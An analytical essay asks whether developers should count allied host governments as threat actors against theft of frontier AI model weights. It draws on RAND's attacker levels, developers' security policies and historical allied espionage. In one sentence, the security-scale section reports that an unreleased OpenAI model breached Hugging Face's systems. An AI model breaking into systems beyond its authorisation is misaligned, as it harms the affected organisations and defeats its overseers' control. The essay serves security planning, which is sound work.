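# Should allied governments count as threat actors for frontier AI model weights?

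## Model weights in allied countries and the question they raise

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A language model computes its answers from prompts using billions of these numbers, so anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without its maker's help. In its 2024 report on protecting weights, RAND, an American research institute, defines them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities, and defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time.

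American companies develop most frontier models, and they try to stop anyone from stealing the weights. Discussion of theft usually focuses on rival states, especially China, but some weights are now, or soon will be, in data centres in allied countries. An allied government is the government of a state that has a treaty alliance or a long-standing intelligence partnership with the developer's home state. For the United States, this includes the governments of Norway and most European Union countries through NATO, and of Britain through both NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. When an allied state is also the host state, meaning the data centre is on its territory, its government has unusual opportunities to steal the weights, which raises the question of whether the developer should defend against it.

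### What one copy is worth

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, enormous amounts of data, and engineering methods that a company develops over years. The weights are the product of all of this. In a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center, cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures are old now, and costs were already rising fast when he gave them. Running a finished model, by contrast, usually cost under half a cent per 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

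A copy of the weights therefore has nearly all the value of the model. Copying the weights also leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice that they have been copied.

The holder of a copy still needs chips, people who understand machine learning, and the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together), which the weights do not always reveal in full. Nevo considered these minor next to the cost of producing the weights, and a government with a serious technology budget can probably obtain them. The amount of hardware needed depends on how the government plans to use the model. Answering a few analysts' questions takes far less than running thousands of copies at once.

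The developer's safeguards mostly stop working once the weights are transferred. A company can monitor what customers ask a model through its own interface and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Someone running the weights on private machines avoids the monitoring and can remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning (further training).

According to Nevo, whether a stolen model loses its value once a better one appears depends on how it is used. In a contest between states over economic or technical progress, the model's age matters, though it might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the fear is that somebody will use the model to do something terrible, a newer model elsewhere doesn't remove that danger. An allied government's likely motives are closer to the competitive kind, so obsolescence should reduce the concern more for an ally than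 for a terrorist group, at least until someone else obtains the copy.

### Friendly parties in a threat model

A threat actor is a person, group or state that a defender plans to defend against. A threat model is a written account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do, and which of them the defences should stop. Choosing which attackers to stop means leaving others out. *Threat model*, a glossary entry by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights nonprofit, says that nobody can protect against every trick or adversary, and describes threat modelling as deciding which threats to take seriously.

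Suppose a family goes away for a month and leaves a spare key with a neighbour. The family's threat model includes burglars, who want jewellery and can force a window. It probably doesn't include safe-crackers, because the family owns no safe. The neighbour is harder to classify, because she is a friend who can walk straight in. She might borrow the car, or hang the key on a hook by her back door, where a burglar could find it. If the two households fell out over a fence, she might also use the key to bargain.

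EFF's (2025) planning guide tells readers to consider whether someone in their trusted network may be an "insider threat", meaning a person who could betray their security. Asking this about a friend does not accuse her of anything, but taking precautions against her can cost money and may end the friendship. Developers face the same tradeoff with allied governments at a much larger scale. RAND, which grades attackers in five steps from amateurs to the top state operations, has called for developers and policymakers to share a common language about threat models.

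### Where the computers are

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that the United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI computing in 2025, China 14 percent and the European Union less than 5 percent. The largest sites are also American. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis at 1,246 megawatts (MW) and the Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at 1,037 MW. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than the Indiana site.

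In Norway, the British data-centre company Nscale is building a campus at Narvik for Microsoft, and Tydal Data Center is fitting out a site for an unnamed American AI laboratory. In Britain, OpenAI paused its Stargate UK project in April 2026, and Microsoft pulled out of a planned Nscale site in Essex in October.

These plans change quickly. In *Introducing Stargate Norway*, OpenAI promised 230 MW at Narvik and 100,000 chips by the end of 2026. OpenAI then did not reach an agreement, and Microsoft rented the capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway*, which draws on satellite images, shows no building in operation in early July and projects 92 MW by the end of the year. The authorities have told Nscale not to expect grid power at the Essex site until the 2030s, according to Dina (2026) in *Microsoft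 reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*.

It can also be hard to tell whose weights will be where. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* reports that OpenAI now intends to lease Narvik capacity through Microsoft. Its models could therefore run there after all, on chips that Nscale probably owns. Tydal involves even more companies. Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026) reports that a subsidiary of the Singapore-registered company Bitdeer owns the site, Bitdeer has contracted 121 MW to Volta Infrastructure, Dell supplies the equipment, and the American laboratory is Volta's customer. The first phase should start at the end of 2026. The site's chairman said the contract forbids him to name the laboratory.

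### Why companies place weights abroad

Chips in a Norwegian data centre can answer a prompt only if the model's weights are loaded on them. Inference, which means running a finished model for users, therefore requires a complete working copy of the weights wherever it happens, even if all the training took place in Texas. Training depends less on location, and copyright law may make it difficult in some countries, so the copies that go abroad will often be there to serve customers.

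Electricity is the reason companies mention most. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that a new power source in the United States took five years on average to join the grid in 2023, against less than two between 2000 and 2007. Using a financial model, they estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data centre roughly $550 million, about 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. Even so, a typical project goes from approval to running chips faster in the United States, in an estimated 24 months, compared with 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. The pressure comes from total demand. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres worldwide will probably draw more than 100 gigawatts by 2030, and the entire American grid has a generating capacity of about 1,250 gigawatts.

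Price matters less than speed in that model, and electricity usually costs less than a tenth of an AI data centre's revenue. OpenAI's explanation for its British pause fits this view a little awkwardly, because the company said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) that progress depended on regulation and the cost of energy. Hydropower in Narvik costs perhaps half as much as electricity in the more expensive parts of Europe, which may partly explain why building there has continued.

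Local opposition adds to the pressure. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that some American counties already have moratoriums on new data centres and that bipartisan bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing in some states. In October 2026 a state senator proposed a three-year moratorium in Virginia, long a centre of the industry, according to a headline in the trade publication DCD.

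Another consideration is latency, the delay between a request and its answer, which grows with distance. The two think tanks disagree about how much it matters today. Brookings treats inference as sensitive to latency now and sees a benefit in running it near users. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the delay is insignificant for most current uses, but expect it to matter for industrial robots, self-driving cars and live translation.

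Many countries have privacy or data-sovereignty laws that require some work to run inside their borders, so a developer that wants those customers has to run its model there. Governments also ask for local computing themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* describes the project as part of a programme for governments that want "sovereign AI capabilities". In such cases, the government that wants the model on its territory is also the one that might count as a threat actor.

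### Three routes to the weights

Covert access means getting the weights by espionage, without the developer's knowledge. An intelligence service might recruit an employee or work through a supplier. Nevo's main example of the second method is the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers hid a back door in routine updates to network-management software. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the attackers singled out more than 200 of them. They had access for about 14 months before anyone caught them. The method would work equally well for an allied service with the same skills.

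Lawful access means obtaining the weights, or entry to the systems that hold them, through legal powers that the developer must obey. A data centre is subject to the law of the place where it is located. Brookings warns that governments may be able to compel companies to disclose data or alter their operations, and that even close allies have legal and intelligence frameworks that do not always match American interests. With lawful access, the company that receives the order at least knows about it.

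A developer might voluntarily give an allied government its model weights so that government scientists can test the model for dangers, so that a defence ministry can run it on a closed network, or as part of an investment deal.

Any of these can end in a government copy, a set of weights on a government's own systems, but they call for different precautions. Encryption may stop a spy yet do nothing against a legal order addressed to whoever holds the keys. Neither encryption nor good lawyers will recover a copy that the developer gave away, so protection has to come from the terms of the gift or from declining to make it.

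### Three harms that could follow

The simplest harm is that the ally itself uses the model for purposes the developer or its home state would have refused. It might run cyber operations with the safeguards removed, or pass the model to its own companies. The motive need not be hostile. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a state whose armed forces depend on a foreign provider could find its access throttled or cut in a crisis, when it needs the model most. A cautious defence ministry might want its own copy for that reason, especially when relations with Washington are poor.

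An onward leak occurs when weights pass from the ally to a third party, such as a rival state. This can happen even if the ally has done nothing wrong. Each additional copy adds machines that hold the weights and people who can reach those machines. Nevo illustrated the risk from people with a hypothetical example. If 50 employees can read the weights, each is 98 percent certain not to leak them, and their choices are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third. He was describing a developer's own staff, but the same calculation applies to a ministry. The final holder gets the same weights whether the ally first obtained them by theft, by order or as a gift.

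The remaining harm is leverage over the developer or its home state, which an ally can have without holding a copy of the weights. Data centres are expensive to build and slow to replace. A host government can threaten to restrict one during an unrelated dispute, and Brookings warns that the cost of moving would make such leverage hard to undo. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare the position of a large host, or a group of hosts acting together, with that of OPEC's members in the oil market. They suggest that a single-digit percentage of the world's data-centre capacity would probably be enough to cause real harm if the hosts could credibly take it offline. A government copy would further strengthen the ally's position, since a threat to cut off service is less effective against a state that can run the model alone. But the developer and its home state also have some leverage, because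 the host still depends on foreign chips and its version of the model will fall behind without the developer's updates.

### Two answers

One answer is that allied governments belong in the threat model. They have their own interests and intelligence services, and once they hold a copy of the weights, the developer cannot take it back or control who gets it next.

The opposing view is that allied governments should not count as threat actors, because security budgets are limited and the most important danger comes from rivals and criminals. On this view, treating allies as threats would raise costs and strain partnerships the United States needs, when treaties, contracts and shared interests already restrain those allies.

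## How security frameworks decide whom to defend against

A developer deciding whether to defend against someone can consider capability (could this actor steal the weights?), intent (would it try?), access (what can it reach already?) and harm (how much damage would follow?). These criteria often point to different conclusions. A rival intelligence service has the capability and probably the intent, but it starts without access. A disgruntled engineer has few resources but already has access. An allied government can be like a neighbour with a spare key, who has access but no intent to steal unless the two households fall out.

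An allied government that hosts a data centre has access and usually some capability to steal model weights. Its intent is uncertain, and the harm from a theft would depend partly on who got the weights next. Whether a framework counts that government as a threat actor therefore depends heavily on which of these criteria it uses. The best-known framework relies mostly on capability.

### RAND's scale of attackers

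That framework comes from RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. The vectors fall into nine categories. Some are familiar, such as stealing passwords or exploiting software flaws. Others involve suppliers, wiretaps, physical entry or recruited employees.

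The researchers then defined five levels of operational capacity by the resources behind a single operation.

| Level | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees |
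| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations |

The 1,000 people in an OC5 operation have expertise years ahead of public knowledge. They also have legal cover, the ability to intercept communications, and infrastructure and access that their state has developed over decades. Each level includes the capacities of the levels below it. RAND defines the levels by attackers' resources, regardless of nationality. This definition overrides the names RAND gives the levels, such as "amateur attempts", which are only illustrations.

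The levels describe operations, so one state can appear at several levels. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers a handful of operations. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. A single $1 billion operation would have used more than a quarter of that, so a state would probably spend that much only on a target it valued very highly.

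For every vector and level, the experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible an attack would be against an average technology company with basic security. RAND defines a 1 as up to a 20 percent chance of success and a 5 as more than 80 percent. Success means getting closer to the weights, since a real theft would usually combine several vectors. Finding and exploiting a previously unknown software flaw scores 1 for an amateur, 4 for a crime syndicate and 5 for either kind of state operation.

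These scores reflect intent slightly, because the experts had to consider whether an attacker would accept a technique's cost and risk if stealing the weights required it. They did not estimate whether a given attacker would want the weights at all, which is the main question when the attacker is an ally.

Once a developer has chosen which attackers to defend against, it can look up the matching security level. SL3 should stop most OC3 operations, SL4 most OC4 operations, and so on. The requirements rise steeply, from two independent layers of security at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, and expected developers to need the national security community's help to reach it. The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder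 an OC5 operation.

RAND's later work keeps the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the five definitions unchanged and applies them to research know-how, for which it lists 44 vectors. It describes the protection an organisation will probably need if it wants to secure a certain asset against a certain class of adversary, and leaves the choice of adversary to the organisation. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes SL5 buildings for running finished models. The adversaries in that paper are the most advanced nation-states, a category also based on capability.

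Part of the scale may be becoming outdated, because it measures attackers by staff and money and its feasibility scores describe 2024. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its Astra model might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity capabilities, and that another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). If AI can do much of a specialist's work, an intelligence service with 100 specialists may be able to mount operations that once needed many more, which would move the smaller allies up the scale along with everyone else.

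### Where allied governments fall

RAND's description of OC4 includes many foreign intelligence agencies. Britain's and France's services almost certainly belong there, and the Dutch and Norwegian services probably do. OC5 is harder to judge. Britain or France could plausibly mount an OC5 operation if stealing a model became a national priority, but a billion dollars would be a lot for Norway's intelligence budget. These placements follow from RAND's definitions, but RAND itself does not rank allied states.

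It does name some states, mostly to show how large government operations can be. It cites a former FBI director's suggestion that China has more than 175,000 hackers, North Korea's alleged cyber spending of $400 million to $800 million, and the 231 cyber operations that US spy agencies carried out in 2011. Its historical cases of supply-chain attacks include one that German intelligence ran with the CIA, so its evidence does at least include friendly services.

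If developers chose threat actors by capability alone, the American government would be at or near the top of every American developer's list. But developers do not generally plan to defend against it, and if they did, they could hardly ask its security agencies for help with SL5. A usable list therefore always involves some judgement about intent or trust, even when it describes attackers only by budget and headcount. Leaving allies off because they are friendly is the same kind of judgement, and the disagreement is about how many friendly governments it should cover.

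Developers still have good reason to give capability more weight than intent. RAND warns that some of the strongest defences could take years to build, and a government's intentions can change after one election, so a developer that waits for evidence of hostility may start building too late. But many capable governments will never attack, and a developer that defends against the full capability of all of them will overspend.

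For covert access, though, adding an ally to the list of threat actors may take little extra work, so the dispute over whether allies count is partly about labelling. A developer that has reached SL4 to defend against China is also protected against British or French operations of the same size, because the defences don't depend on which country is attacking. The security team might need to watch a few more recruitment routes and suppliers.

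### What changes when the ally is the host

That reasoning assumes the ally attacks from outside. So does most of RAND's analysis of states, which concerns a foreign nation trying to copy the weights secretly. But RAND also warns briefly that organisations will have a much harder time if they are based in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. The warning is about where the organisation is based, but it extends naturally to an American company's data centre in Norway or Britain, because the building is on the host's soil.

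Several feasibility scores look wrong for a host government. An armed break-in scores 2 for an OC4 operation and a military takeover scores 1, partly because a foreign state would risk having its agents arrested or would face severe retaliation. A host government controls the police who would make the arrests. RAND's own example of a military takeover is domestic. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent soldiers into data centres across the country. Nobody expects this in Narvik, but the example shows that an army can take over data centres in its own country without OC5 resources.

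The framework also has a vector called "organizationally approved access", in which some or all of a company's leaders knowingly cooperate. It scores 3 at OC4 and 5 at OC5. One example is Carnivore, an internet wiretapping tool that the FBI used with court authorisation. A government that can compel cooperation by law should do better than those scores at any level of resources, because it does not have to deceive or bribe anyone.

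RAND already makes one exception for access. Its OC3 level groups crime syndicates with insiders, who have far fewer resources but can reach sensitive systems from the start. RAND groups the two because defending against them takes a similar amount of investment, although the measures differ. An allied host government is something like an insider with a state's resources, so it has no obvious place on a single scale of resources. RAND tells readers to adjust their defences where an attacker does not match its category, and the adjustment for a host would have to be large.

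### Anthropic's shifting scope

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about whom it does and does not try to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Until 2026 it was built around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which became stricter as models became more capable. In May 2025 the company applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time or a conspicuous amount of bandwidth.

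Also in May 2025, the company narrowed the ASL-3 standard, which had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a capable state had recruited or coerced. The revised footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders, and sophisticated insiders in general (Anthropic 2026, version history). This left most serious state operations outside the standard's scope. The exclusion applied to allies and rivals alike, so the company did not have to decide whether to treat them differently.

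Anthropic's old policy committed it to stronger security, at about RAND's SL4, for more capable models, with an exception if competitors did not take similar measures. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that SL4 is now a recommendation to the whole industry, while Anthropic commits by itself only to keeping its ASL-3 protections. The company argues that a developer that slows down alone falls behind less careful ones, and that the world may be no safer as a result.

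The passage most relevant to allies is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July. It covers models that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that stolen weights will not make anyone, including groups backed by top-tier states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require roughly SL4, calibrated to the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible industry-wide safety regime. Actors inside such a regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights."

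The phrase "each other's" suggests that Anthropic means AI developers, which have weights of their own. Its reasoning seems to rest on the harm test. If two companies must follow the same safety rules and someone reliably enforces them, stealing the other's weights might be costly and illegal, but it probably would not lead to an engineered pandemic. A thief's capability and intent matter less when it cannot do much damage with the weights.

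Applying this to governments goes beyond what Anthropic wrote, but the same logic can extend to them. An allied government could come off the list if it accepted binding rules on how it used and stored frontier models, and someone outside it could check that it followed them. Existing alliances fall well short of that. The NATO treaty covers mutual defence and has no rules for model weights. The EU's AI Act exempts military and national-security uses, so it does not bind the agencies most likely to want a copy. Counting general trust between allies as a regime would mean ignoring the word "credible" in the recommendation.

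Even a strict version would exempt allies only as a source of catastrophic harm, which is the policy's subject. A government could follow every safety rule and still pass the weights to a domestic company it favors, or use its position as host as leverage in a trade dispute.

Elsewhere Anthropic is much less trusting of friendly parties. For the same class of models, it recommends controls strong enough that no employee, including its chief executive, could cause a catastrophe. The position carries too much access for the company to rely on good intentions, even though it presumably doesn't suspect its chief executive of planning harm. The same argument supports listing an allied host as a threat actor, and it makes the listing less of an insult. The analogy is weaker on enforcement, because a company can require its executives to accept controls but cannot require the Norwegian government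 to do so.

### What other developers cover

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the security chapter, OpenAI promises to protect weights from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise" through measures that include encryption, approval by several people and inspections of the physical sites. A separate entry covers the screening and monitoring of insiders. The chapter identifies no class of outside attacker, so a reader cannot tell whether the measures are meant to stop a criminal gang, China or France. It is also unclear whether "unauthorized" covers access by a host government, since a court order is a kind of authorisation.

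OpenAI (2026) calls its older *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework ties safeguards to what a model can do, with thresholds named High and Critical. After OpenAI revised it in 2025, a critic writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* wished the company had said which actors it planned to resist and which it did not, and cited Anthropic's policy as an example to follow. OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026.

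The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends about SL2 for models that could give significant help with weapons or cyberattacks, and about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. By adopting the levels, the company also adopts RAND's way of describing attackers, which classifies states by their resources and does not treat friendly ones separately.

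The EU code of practice comes closest to requiring developers to say whether they count allied governments as threat actors. Developers that sign it must specify the threat actors their security is meant to stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders and any other actors they expect. Each developer decides whether that last group includes any states. Signatories give their full frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office, so a company that listed EU governments as threat actors would be in the awkward position of telling an EU institution about it. That may be one reason to expect vague wording, whatever a company's security team believes.

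### A worked example

Combining the tests into an estimate of expected loss shows how much each one matters. The expected loss from an actor is the chance that it tries to get the weights, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the resulting harm. Capability and access both affect the chance of success. All the numbers in this example are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units, with the harm from a rival state getting the weights set at 100.

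| Invented input, for one year | Rival state | Allied host |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Harm if it succeeds | 100 | 30 |
| Expected loss | 27 | 1.2 |

The host is more likely to succeed because it starts with access. Its harm of 30 is the sum of 10 for its own use of the model and 20 for a one-in-five chance that its copy reaches the rival. RAND gives attacks on less secure extra copies its top feasibility score for state attackers. With these inputs, the rival is more than 20 times as important as the host.

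Suppose the developer has been too optimistic about the ally. If the host's attempts always succeeded, the expected loss from the host would rise only from 1.2 to 1.5. If every copy it obtained reached the rival, the harm would be 110 and the expected loss 4.4. But if the host were certain to make an attempt, the expected loss would be 24, nearly the same as the rival's. The chance of an attempt affects the result most because it starts near zero and could rise many times over, while the host's chance of success is already high and the harm can grow less than fourfold. RAND's scores don't measure the chance of an attempt, so the evidence for it has to come from how allies have behaved.

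However, a low rank does not settle whether to take precautions. Suppose that keeping the encryption keys outside the host country costs 1 unit a year and reduces the host's chance of success from 0.80 to 0.20. If the chance of an attempt is 5 percent, this saves 0.9 units, slightly less than it costs. At 6 percent, it saves 1.08 units and is worth doing. Hardly anyone could know the probability that precisely. The developer might find it easier to ask whether the precaution also helps against the rival. If it lowers the rival's chance of success by a single percentage point, that saves another 0.9 units, and the precaution is worth taking even at 5 percent.

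In many cases, a tight budget should still go first to defending against the rival. If the same 1 unit, spent on better monitoring, would cut the rival's chance of success from 0.30 to 0.25, it would reduce the expected loss by 4.5 units. This is the strongest part of the argument for leaving allies off the list, and it holds as long as the developer still has such opportunities.

The risk also depends on the length of time considered. A 5 percent chance each year becomes about 40 percent over ten years if the years are independent. They are unlikely to be, since a serious quarrel between the two governments could raise the risk for a long time. Any one model will be obsolete long before the ten years are up, but the developer will keep loading new models into the same data centre.

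The formula also treats the chance of an attempt and the chance of success as separate, which fits a spy better than a host government. A spy who fails may cause a diplomatic crisis, but a ministry whose legal demand is refused has lost very little, so it may be willing to try for a much smaller benefit. Precautions that make success less likely could therefore also reduce the number of attempts, and the calculation above would undervalue them.

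## Espionage and intelligence sharing between allies

The best evidence on whether an allied government would try to take model weights is how allies have treated each other's secrets. They have often spied on each other, but most of the famous cases are political spying, in which one government reads another's messages to learn what it thinks or plans. Taking weights would instead be theft of technology. The United States and Britain also ran the best-known operations, mostly against smaller allies, whereas an American developer has to worry about what those allies might do to it.

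### Reading allies' messages

During the Cold War, many governments bought their encryption machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company with customers in more than 120 countries. Miller (2020), in *'The intelligence coup of the century'*, revealed that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had secretly owned the company since 1970 and rigged its machines. At times in the 1980s, about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the US National Security Agency (NSA) decoded and used came from Crypto machines.

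Those governments included four NATO allies, Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy, according to the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of Miller's article. The company sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to the rest, so its two owners had to decide who was friendly, and they often disagreed. American officials wanted to sell the rigged machines to almost any country. Wolbert Smidt, a former BND director, complained that the Americans wanted to treat allies the way they treated the Third World.

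The BND left the partnership in 1993, partly because it feared European outrage if the operation became public. The CIA bought the German share for $17 million and, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, became sole owner on 30 June 1994. It kept the company running until 2018.

Switzerland is neutral rather than an American ally, but its part in the Crypto AG affair is relevant to developers with data centres abroad. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, found that from autumn 1993 the Swiss foreign intelligence service had reliable information that foreign agencies owned the company and that it exported machines with weak encryption. The service collected the technical details so that it could read the messages too, and later did so with American consent. The committee considered this legal but objected that no defence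 minister had heard about the cooperation until the one in office during the inquiry. A minister who sincerely promises a developer that nobody will touch its servers may not know what the intelligence service is doing.

Britain's operation against Belgacom was also political spying, but its methods would work well against a company that holds weights. Belgacom was Belgium's largest telecommunications company and was mostly owned by the Belgian state. The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018) reports that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, lured three engineers with access to sensitive systems to a fake version of LinkedIn, which put malware on their computers. GCHQ then stole their keys to the secure parts of the network and broke into the most sensitive systems in stages between January and December 2011.

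Belgacom noticed a faulty email server in 2012 and took it for a routine problem. The company realised in June 2013 that someone had broken in, and learned that it was Britain's GCHQ in September, when *Der Spiegel* published documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. GCHQ seems to have wanted the network's traffic. VRT NWS's *Britain’s GCHQ hacked Belgacom’s computers* reports that GCHQ intercepted the communications of customers including NATO and the EU. The malware encrypted whatever it collected, and Belgian investigators could not decrypt all of it, so they never established exactly what GCHQ took.

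The malware also sent its data out during business hours, when it blended in with ordinary traffic. Model weights are much larger than emails. RAND puts the size of frontier models in the terabytes, so copying one quickly would stand out, though copying it slowly might not. Copying a 2-terabyte model in 30 days would require about 770 kilobytes per second, which is less than a video call between a few people uses. GCHQ probably had access to Belgacom's systems for at least two years, according to leaks from the Belgian inquiry that the South China Morning Post reported. Over two years, the rate falls to about 32 kilobytes per second, but the model would be worth far less by the end, so a thief has to weigh that loss of value against the risk of detection.

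Belgium did very little in response. According to Hope's *British intelligence hacked Belgacom then sabotaged investigation*, which cites a leaked prosecutor's document, the British government refused to help the investigation on the grounds that cooperation could endanger its "sovereignty, security and public order". Europol, the EU's police agency, also refused. A senior prosecutor rejected calling Snowden as a witness because it might anger the United States, whose help Belgium needed against terrorism. There were no arrests, sanctions or apologies. Belgacom committed more than $55 million to better security.

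The Belgian case weakens the argument that fear of embarrassment will deter allies. Belgium depended on its more powerful partners and was reluctant to confront them. If a small ally stole weights from an American company, the ally would depend on the United States, and the threat of punishment would be more credible.

Snowden's documents showed in 2013 that the United States had monitored the mobile phone of Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor. In 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR and several European partners reported that Denmark's military intelligence service, the FE, had helped the United States spy on European leaders. The cooperation ran from 2012 to 2014, and the targets included leading politicians in Germany, Sweden and Norway, according to DW's *Danish secret service helped US spy on Merkel*. The Times of Israel's *US reported to have spied on Merkel, European allies with Danish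 help* describes how the NSA could access text messages, calls and internet traffic, including searches and chats. DR relied on nine people with access to classified FE information. An internal FE working group had presented a report on the spying to the agency's management in May 2015.

Denmark thus let one ally use infrastructure on its soil to spy on several others. Basic Thinking, a technology site and a weaker source, reports that the NSA apparently also spied on Danish ministries and a defence company. In 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Trump administration had told its agencies to step up spying on Greenland. The Week's *Denmark to grill US envoy on Greenland spying report* quotes Denmark's foreign minister as objecting that "we do not spy on friends", although the FE had helped the NSA spy on Denmark's allies.

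### Stealing allies' technology

The Pollard case falls between political spying and technology theft. Jonathan Pollard, an analyst for US Navy intelligence, sold large quantities of classified documents to Israel in 1984 and 1985. The FBI arrested him in November 1985 after his colleagues became suspicious. He received a life sentence in 1987 and left prison on parole in 2015. Most of what he sold was military intelligence about other countries, but the Israeli office that ran him specialised in scientific and technical information.

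*Economic Espionage* (Cooper, 1996) is the fullest public account of allies stealing American technology. David Cooper, an official of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gave it as a statement to the Senate Intelligence Committee. It covers five allies, which he called Countries A to E. According to Cooper, Country A's office for scientific and technological intelligence paid an American government employee for classified military documents, a description that fits Pollard. A US intelligence agency judged Country A's espionage against the United States the most aggressive of any ally's. Country A used what it collected to build up its arms industry, and also to sell or trade to other countries, so some American secrets probably spread beyond Country A.

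Country B's espionage is the best comparison for the theft of model weights. In the late 1980s, its intelligence service recruited agents in the European offices of three American computer and electronics firms. The agents apparently stole unusually sensitive technical information for a struggling company in Country B. The service targeted technology rather than war plans because Country B wanted its own arms industry and could afford one only by exporting. Using stolen designs, it could offer advanced weapons without paying for the research.

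Every part of this case has a counterpart today. The victims were American technology companies with offices in an allied country, and the thief worked through local staff to help a domestic firm that was falling behind. A European government with a struggling national AI company would have much the same motive.

Cooper's testimony, GAO's *Economic Espionage* (1996), did not name the countries, but whoever archived one copy added a rumour that Country A was Israel, B France, C Germany and D Japan. An earlier GAO document, also titled *Economic Espionage* (1992), did name countries. It reported that spying by France, Israel and the Soviet Union had saved them billions of dollars and many years of research and development. The main attraction of stealing model weights is also that it saves money and time.

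Allies differ in how actively they spy and in who collects the information. Country C's intelligence service helped a domestic firm get technology for missile defence work, though it was less active than Country B's. Country D had no official foreign intelligence service, but its government got much of the information that its private companies collected abroad for their own purposes. A threat model that covered only intelligence agencies would leave out Country D.

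American agencies had no sign that Country E's intelligence service was targeting the United States, but they worried that technology reaching Country E would probably end up in countries to which the United States would not sell. Country E's government had a small staff for industrial security, and business interests often overrode its rules. Country E would therefore be a poor place to keep a copy of a model's weights, even though it would pass any test of intent.

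Cooper was relaying what the FBI and intelligence agencies had told GAO. His examples are thirty years old, and many are allegations or suspicions. In 1996 Congress made stealing trade secrets for a foreign government a federal crime. Two years later, the *Annual Report to Congress on Foreign Collection and Industrial Espionage* (1998) still listed some traditional allies among the countries seeking American trade secrets and critical technologies. According to a statement to a 1996 Senate hearing, archived by the Federation of American Scientists, some friendly countries collected sensitive information more easily than adversaries did because they had so much legitimate access.

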